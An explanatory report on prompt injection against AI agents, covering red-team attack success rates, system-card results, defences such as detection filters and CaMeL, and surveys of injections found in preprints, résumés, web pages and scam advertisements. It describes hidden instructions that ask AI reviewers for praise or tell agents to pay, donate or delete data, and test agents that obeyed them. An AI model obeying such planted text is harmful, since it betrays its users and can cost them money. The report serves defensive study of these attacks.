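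CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that attack success rates differed sharply between models and did not consistently follow capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge but very different attack success rates. A company choosing a model for an agent would therefore have to look at injection tests specifically.

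### One percent, a hundred times

An attack success rate of half a percent or one percent is low but still leaves a risk. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported a 1 percent success rate in Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker, and described it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

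1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success (*p*), an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With a hundred attempts, which cost almost nothing to send by email, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and with 500 it exceeds 99 percent.

Real attempts are not independent. If one of a hundred applications always obeys the injection and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is again 1 percent, but an attacker who picks one application at random and tries it a hundred times still has only a 1 percent chance of success. Most systems fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and several tests have measured where.

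CAISI repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported Gray Swan's results for strong attacks with up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat took its Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which the attacker had up to 200 attempts against an agent operating a graphical interface. The last column gives the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

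| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success over a hundred, because the easy targets are breached early and later attempts go into the hard ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark that sets attacking programs against defending ones, shows how much targets can differ in difficulty. With the same model and the same basic attacker, more than 70 percent of attempts succeeded in seven scenarios, while none of the 50 attempts succeeded in three others.

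An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, as CAISI's testers did, and the success rate then rises from one attempt to the next. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it.

Independence between results matters less when the attacker sends one email to many people. If each of a thousand assistants has a 1 percent chance of following the instruction, the attacker can expect an average of ten successes, even if the results are linked, for instance because everyone uses the same model. Linked results make it more likely that either no assistants fail or very many fail together.

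### What the system cards report

Developers publish the results of their own tests in system cards, long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic included an unusually detailed section on prompt injection in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 2026. Gray Swan ran one of the tests, using 1,804 attacks from its competitions in 37 scenarios. Each rate is the probability that an attacker succeeds within the given number of attempts.

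| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from a company other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic published this comparison, and the test conditions were not the same for all models. Its own models ran with classifiers that passed requests touching on dangerous topics, such as hacking, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs but seems to have made little difference, because the rate of successful attacks was about the same with and without the older model. Anthropic understood that Gray Swan had used the public versions of the other companies' models, which may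 include extra safeguards.

These numbers also depend on the age of the benchmark. When Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave its rate after 15 attempts as 2.0 percent, but the September card gives 4.8 percent. In the meantime, Gray Swan had updated the attacks, and Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The newer test also used the classifiers, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference.

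Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then let it make 200 attempts per scenario against the new ones. Anthropic reported the results with and without its "probes", detectors that check each tool call's result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

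| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best of the Claude models on the fixed benchmark and worst of these three against Shade. The attack success rate against it in coding was 0.3 percent after 15 attempts on the fixed benchmark, but more than 9 percent after a single attempt by Shade. A company choosing a model for its coding agents would pick Fable 5.1 from the first table but Sonnet 5 from the second. Shade had trained on the scenarios used in the test, which an outside attacker could not do, so its success rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker could expect.

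How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, although the same model did badly with a graphical interface. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the fixed benchmark were also against agents using a graphical interface.

The most encouraging result, reported in The Decoder's headline, is that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in which Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. The scenarios were not a random sample of everything a browser agent meets, and attackers will look for whatever they left out. Even with a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. According to the September card, its browser attacks came from tests on an older model,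 Opus 4.7, and still succeeded against more recent models when the additional safeguards were off.

Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026), but progress has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable regressions. Anthropic had already replaced Fable 5.1 by November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

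### Filters and false alarms

Anthropic's probes are detection filters, the oldest type of defence, which developers first proposed in 2022. Microsoft offers a detection filter called Prompt Shields. Claude Code's auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past checks on both input and output.

In the tests with Shade, the probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78 percent. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell by only 42 percent, because an attacker with 200 attempts can fail at most of them and still succeed once. Both figures cover only missed attacks, but a filter can also err by blocking harmless material.

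Suppose a filter detects 99 percent of injections and wrongly raises an alarm for 1 percent of harmless inputs. Suppose also that one input in 10,000 contains an injection. Out of a million inputs, the filter would sort them like this:

| | Injections | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Of the filter's 10,098 alarms, only 99, or about 1 percent, are real, even though the filter is 99 percent accurate on both attacks and harmless inputs. An employee who checks the alarms would find about a hundred harmless messages for every attack, and would soon be tempted to approve messages without reading them. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to reduce false alarms from one in a hundred harmless inputs to about one in 10,000.

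The result depends heavily on how common injections are. If one input in a hundred contained an injection, half the inputs the same filter flagged would be real injections. A public inbox that attackers have discovered might come close to that rate, but a company's internal documents probably would not.

The filter in the example reduces the number of unnoticed injections from 100 to one, but it also raises 9,999 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the application responds to an alarm. If it discards the message, people will lose mail they need. If it only asks for confirmation before the next sensitive action, a false alarm does much less harm.

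The 99 percent figure is also optimistic, because developers measure detection on attacks they already have. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and others in which adapted attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, and advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Training models to rank instructions

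Filters leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train it to rank instructions by source, with the developer first and web pages and other tool results last. OpenAI researchers proposed such an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The model trains on conversations in which lower-ranking text contradicts higher-ranking text, and learns to follow the higher-ranking text. SecAlign, a related method from 2025, trains the model on pairs of answers to a prompt that contains an injection. One answer carries out the user's task and the other follows the injection, and training makes the first more likely.

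The method adds no step when the application runs and needs no list of forbidden phrases. Its main drawbacks are the training it requires and the instructions that the model wrongly ignores. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a web page wants it to obey text from a low-ranking source. If the training is too strict, the model will refuse useful work.

The effect of this training is hard to isolate because developers change many things between models. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that robustness depended more on the model family and how its developer had trained it than on general capability, which suggests that training matters a great deal. Of the attacks in their collection, 16 percent succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants had developed 344 of those attacks against the older model and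 none against the newer one, so the comparison overstates Gemini 3 Pro's advantage.

The same competition included Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injections. It was one of the open-weight models, which Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust than Claude or GPT-5. The competition did not include the same model without the special training, so the training may still have helped, but it did not make the model as robust as those from the leading developers.

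In a related but simpler defence, the application labels or transforms untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, much as developers tried to do with quotation marks in 2022. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. David C accepts that such marking makes injections harder.

### CaMeL and plans made in advance

A third group of defences can stop the model from carrying out an injected instruction even when it treats the instruction as fully legitimate. The main example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model plans the task, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted data.

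Suppose a user writes, "Send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in Ana's last email." CaMeL would deal with this request in the following steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Ana's email, extracts an address from it, finds the minutes and sends them to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, begins to run the program and fetches the email.
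3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags the address with a record of where it came from. The minutes carry a similar tag, which can record who is allowed to see them.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy forbids sending these minutes to an address taken from an email, the interpreter refuses the call.

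If Ana's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the privileged model never sees the email. An attacker can still try to corrupt a value the program uses, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The fixed plan would not prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the tags and the policy.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, with comparable performance on the users' tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and its security as substantially better than that of three simpler defences: spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, and limiting the agent to the tools a task seems to need.

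CAISI had raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 11 to 81 percent by writing better attacks, so a defence's good score there would normally deserve suspicion. This score deserves less, because CAISI's testers improved their attacks by finding wording that worked on the model, and the interpreter applies its policy regardless of wording. An attacker would have to find a mistake in the policy or the software, which a developer can then correct.

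The design makes the system less flexible. It cannot turn a request such as "deal with whatever has come in today" into a complete program in advance, because the right steps depend on what is in the messages. Someone also has to write the policies, which interrupt legitimate work if they are too strict and let data out if they are too loose. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also examines a newer difficulty, injections that pass from one agent to another. *CaMeLoT* adds formal rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

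CaMeL also doesn't protect the recruiter from the doctored CV. Tracking the flow of information can stop a stranger's text from triggering an action, but not from influencing a model's opinion of that text. The quarantined model has to read the CV, including the hidden text, to score it, so the program can run exactly as intended and still return the score the candidate wanted.

Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system based on similar principles. PYMNTS describes it as preventing indirect injection "deterministically", meaning by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Here too, the guarantee applies only to what the rules cover.

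### Whether the flaw is manageable

In December 2025, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection can, so developers should treat it as a permanent risk. David C added that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged the same month that the problem may never be fully solved.

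The centre fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose developers had done little about the danger. Defaults improved only after about a decade of data leaks. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow.

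The optimistic case rests on results for recent Claude models and on designs like CaMeL. An attacker who succeeded 63 percent of the time after 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 might never succeed with the same attacks on Fable 5.1. If the application also limits what the agent can do, a rare successful attack may do no harm. Companies accept imperfect protection against fraud and ordinary phishing, and could treat injection the same way.

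Willison (2025) rejects the comparison between prompt injection defences and other imperfect security measures, as he had rejected defences that were 99 percent effective in 2022. Correcting a mistake in a parameterised query restores full protection, but a developer who trains a model on a successful attack cannot tell how many other attacks would still work.

The tests support this objection, which is strong against training and filters. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled with a newer benchmark, and Shade broke Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 scenarios soon after it had looked almost immune in a fixed test. The objection is much weaker against CaMeL, because its interpreter can enforce a rule every time. David C recommends the same kind of safeguard and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on it. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, since a developer can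 accept that the model will always be confusable and still prevent it from sending the minutes to a stranger.

They differ in practice over agents that people want to leave unsupervised with a full inbox, a browser and permission to act. Fixed rules would remove much of such an agent's appeal, so its owner has to rely largely on training and filters. The attack success rates in the system cards may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters. But if an agent can make payments, even Fable 5.1's rate of 1 percent after 15 attempts gives an attacker good reason to keep trying.

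## Prompt injection in actual use, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that its journalists had found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, research papers posted online before peer review. The instructions asked any AI tool a reviewer might use for a favourable report. The authors had written them in white or tiny lettering so that human readers would not notice. The authors came from 14 universities in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*.

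Unlike the researchers who attacked Slack AI and Copilot to find flaws to report, these authors apparently wanted better reviews. The instructions found in their papers show that someone placed them there, but not that any author got a better review. An instruction could cause harm only if a reviewer gave the paper to a language model, the model obeyed the instruction, and the altered review affected a decision. Accounts of real-world prompt injection often fail to separate placing an instruction from these later steps, and treat every placed instruction as a successful attack.

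### Papers that ask for praise

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three gave AI reviewers a detailed outline. Seven of the manuscripts contained the same sentence. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor, pointed out that many authors seem to have copied the text from one another. Attacks on the remote-work bot had spread on Twitter in much the same way.

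One author told Nikkei that he had come to think the practice was inappropriate and had withdrawn his paper. Another defended it as a countermeasure to "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI at all. The hidden text would not affect a reviewer who read the paper without AI. But a request for praise also improves the author's own chances, and an author who only wanted to catch reviewers using AI could have asked the model to insert an odd, harmless phrase instead.

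Whether models obey such requests depends on the model and the wording. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of one prompt from a real preprint. The model ignored the request to leave out negative points. It wrote a positive review, but it also rated the paper very highly without the hidden text, so the test gave no evidence that the prompt had helped.

Prompts that researchers design for the purpose can work better. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about AI tools in peer review, summarises an experiment with four commercial models and 26 papers rejected by the machine-learning conference ICLR. Carefully written prompts reliably changed the tone of the reviews or disrupted the process altogether. More recent evaluations found that some AI reviewers were still highly vulnerable while others were much more resistant, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026).

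The same review describes a way to influence an AI reviewer without hidden instructions. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their AI-review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Authors could therefore still sway an AI reviewer through presentation even if a journal removed all hidden text. Human reviewers also respond to good writing, so it is hard to say where legitimate editing ends.

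### Hidden text in résumés

Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025) called the hidden requests an obvious extension of a trick that job applicants were already using. The largest study of that trick, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that took part in the research. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to 2019.

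Their detector first looked for text that a person could not see, such as text that was too small or too close in colour to the background. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was a manipulation attempt or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent.

In more than 90 percent of these, the hidden text was only job vocabulary, such as lists of skills or phrases copied from the job advertisement. It gave the software no instruction, so it was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. Applicants were hiding such text in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, presumably to satisfy programs that search for keywords. Hiding keywords is closer to evasion, as when the spammer added office words to an advertisement.

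| | Applicant matching | Applicant tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés examined | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| With hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of those with an instruction | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Résumés with an instruction, calculated | about 94 | about 45 |

In total, about 139 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. Applicants do use these to seek a model's approval, but rarely in this sample.

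The 1 percent figure could be too high or too low, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. Manual checks suggested that about 14 percent of the detector's 2,030 findings were false alarms, which would leave about 1,750. Zhang and colleagues also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3 percent of cleared résumés. Because most résumés were not flagged, even a rate well below 3 percent could double the estimate.

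In half-yearly figures from applicant-tracking systems, the share of doctored résumés rose from between 0.6 and 0.8 percent before 2024 to about 1.2 percent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. The fall is easy to miss because the study's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper that introduces a résumé-screening benchmark, repeats this. The estimated number of doctored résumés in the applicant-matching system kept growing because more people were applying.

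General-purpose detectors performed badly on these documents. In a test with 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, one detector found only seven of the 100 and another found five. A third found 87, but only by flagging more than nine in ten of all the résumés, which would be useless to a recruiter. These tools search for suspicious instructions, but a hidden list of programming languages looks like any other part of a résumé. Comparing what a page displays with what software extracts from it worked much better. HireEZ now uses both of the study's own detectors in its products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

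The study does not show whether the hidden text helped anyone, because the résumé data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers avoided experiments on live systems that might have affected applicants. *ResumeShield* proposes a better measure for future tests, which counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes.

### What a crawl of the web found

A prompt injection on a public web page can reach more readers than one in a paper or résumé, because anyone's agent may open the page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for such agents. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues (2026) measured how common these traps were. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive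 of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and then reviewed the matches, because articles and tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases. In the archive they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, which averaged 42 injections each because some sites repeat the same text on every page. Targeted searches with two other services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

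The method would miss injections in other languages, in unfamiliar wording, or on pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors. Common Crawl also omits most social media. The true number of injections is therefore higher, by an unknown amount.

The stated aims were mostly less sinister than the word "attack" suggests:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, for instance by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
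| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than the total because an injection can have more than one purpose. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had injections of both kinds. Many site owners seem to be trying to spoil the data of companies that copy their pages without permission. About 78 percent of the injections came from a site's own operator and 1.4 percent from visitors, for example in comments. Instructions planted by a stranger on someone else's site, the danger Rehberger described in 2023, were therefore a small part of what the survey found.

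Site owners also leave these instructions in place. Where a page had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. Most injections were invisible to human visitors, often because they were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

To test whether models would follow injected instructions, the researchers took 100 different injections from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

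| Models | Runs | Injection obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) |
| Proprietary | 800 | 5 (0.6%) |

Attacks succeeded in 1.6 percent of runs overall. The rate was highest, at 3.9 percent, when the model received only the page's plain text, probably because this removed the signs that the instruction had been hidden. Some of the apparent resistance in other formats occurred because long pages exceeded what certain models could process. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it.

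These models had no tools and could only write a summary, so a model that obeyed an injection might do nothing worse than answer in German. An agent with access to an inbox could do more damage, but its developer might also have added protections. The rate was low mainly because most of the injections were crude. The people who wrote them didn't know which model would read them, whereas participants in Gray Swan's competitions could watch an agent respond and try again.

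### A rise of 32 percent from an unknown base

Google searched several editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. Its staff looked for common phrases, used Gemini to classify whether each seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that injections in the malicious category increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

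Google published no counts, so the 32 percent rise could be from 25 to 33 injections or from 2,500 to 3,300. The smaller rise would mean little, because one person's experiment could account for it. The figure also covers only the malicious category, meaning attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google found many others that it considered harmless or even helpful, such as a website's request that AI summaries include relevant context.

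Even the malicious injections Google found were unsophisticated. Most seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and Google did not see significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. It thought a simple command to delete a visitor's files was unlikely to work. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now more useful targets and criminals can use AI to prepare attacks more cheaply. That forecast is reasonable, but the survey measured only what people had placed on web pages.

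The security company Forcepoint published its own survey the same week, with ten injections from live websites. Similar wording across sites is weak evidence of organised attackers, although OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a summary of Forcepoint's findings, treats it as a sign of them. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of all injections, including the defensive ones, and the academics who used identical hidden sentences were presumably not organised attackers.

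### An advertisement with 24 attempts

The clearest early example of a fraudster using prompt injection is a web page found in December 2025 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. It also contained hidden text for an AI system to read, stating that the advertisement had already passed review. Companies that sell advertising space may use such systems to reject scams, so approval would have been worth money to the seller. One page contained 24 attempts to deliver the instruction, which suggests more effort than someone would put into a prank.

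Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to bypass an AI advertising review. Unit 42 presents it as the first real-world bypass of such a review, but adds that it knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had succeeded against a review system in use.

The report also describes twelve cases the company found by monitoring web traffic. Several were attempts to make agents spend money: one page had an instruction to buy running shoes, another had one to make a donation, and two sites had the same instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. One case promoted an imitation of a betting site. Others were closer to jokes or protests, such as a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

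Unit 42 rated the severity of each case by what its author appeared to want. A hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with a database ever reads it. Similarly, the finding that 14.2 percent of intents involved destroying data counts requests, whether or not any data was deleted. The company published this percentage without the total behind it.

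Unit 42's report begins with a notice asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. That notice is also a prompt injection under the broad definitions in some of these surveys. A count that includes such notices is weak evidence of crime unless the injections are also sorted by purpose.

### The three-dollar licence

Unlike the other surveys, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, tested agents on the fraudulent pages it had found. One site posed as software documentation and told programmers' agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The site's owner had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help would be more likely to find it. Ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites.

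Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. To measure the worst case, Zscaler told the agent to work independently and gave it no spending limit. Four models made the fraudulent payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been the least robust model in Gray Swan's competition on indirect injection. If the agent had asked its owner before paying, the owner would have had a chance to spot the fraud.

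The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models that the copy was the official site. The results depended on what else the model could see:

| Information given to the model | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None of 26 |
| The fake site and other sources, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
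| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A trustworthy reference thus protected every model in the test. In the two errors, the agent misjudged a website, and it had no payment tool in this part of the experiment.

Zscaler concluded that its results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the payments and errors happened only in Zscaler's own tests. The cryptocurrency wallet on the licence site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thought the owner might have used it for earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an AI agent had sent it, because the site showed the same offer to human programmers.

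Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) made clear that the results came from Zscaler's sandbox, but the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) stated that the campaigns had caused financial losses. That statement came from an AI-generated summary in the same monitor that had counted the Google Drive demonstration as an incident. A count of victims based on the monitor would therefore include payments made by Zscaler's test agent.

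The surveys also overlap. Both Unit 42 and Zscaler list the site that told agents to buy running shoes, so adding their findings together would count it twice.

### Tools for sale

In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals on underground forums were developing and selling tools based on indirect prompt injection. It called the methods "still experimental" but "explicitly not hypothetical". Some sellers charged by subscription, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026).

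Another report, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), followed in August. It relied on Proofpoint's research, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other or a growing trade.

An advertisement is good evidence that a seller expects to find buyers, but it does not show that the product works, and sellers on criminal forums are not reliable sources. Still, a subscription would let more people carry out attacks if it worked. The people who found EchoLeak spent three months studying Copilot, and few fraudsters would do the same for an uncertain reward. If a tool supplied tested injections, its customers would need only a list of email addresses. Researchers have found that many attacks work on more than one model, so a seller could supply the same collection of injections to many customers.

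### Few confirmed victims

In each case below, the evidence that someone placed an injection is much stronger than the evidence of what happened next.

| Evidence | Placed | Read by a system in use | Obeyed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 17 found by Nikkei | Not shown | In some experiments | Not shown |
| Résumés | About 139 with instructions | Passed through hiring software, but not necessarily a language model | Not tested | Not shown |
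| Web pages in the academic survey | 15,387 injections | Not shown | In 1.6% of test runs | Not shown |
| Scam advertisement | Yes | Not shown | No confirmed case | Not shown |
| False software licence | Yes | Only in the finder's test | By 4 of 26 models in that test | No victim identified |

Most of the organisations that publish such findings sell protection against the attacks. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Forcepoint and Proofpoint are security vendors, and Google sells both AI and security products. Their evidence is still useful because they see more web and email traffic than most academics can. Their commercial interest is most likely to affect which cases they choose and how they describe them, as with the "bypass" that nobody had confirmed. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues is the most helpful check because it gives its sample size and includes the many injections that pose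 little threat.

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a French-language article from May, described prompt injection as an emerging threat with only a handful of documented victims so far. Darktrace sells email protection and would gain from reporting more victims, which makes the statement more credible. It also fits MITRE's decision two months later to keep labelling indirect injection as Demonstrated.

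A small number of confirmed victims could mean that successful attacks are rare, or that people seldom recognise them. A phishing victim usually has a message they remember answering. In an indirect injection, the assistant's owner may never have opened the email or seen the hidden part of the web page that carried the attack. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need a record of the text that entered the prompt and each tool the model then called, which many companies may not keep.

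The 2022 attack on the remote-work bot is unusually well documented because all of it happened in public. But if an agent pays $3 for a worthless licence, its owner may see only a small software charge on that month's bill.
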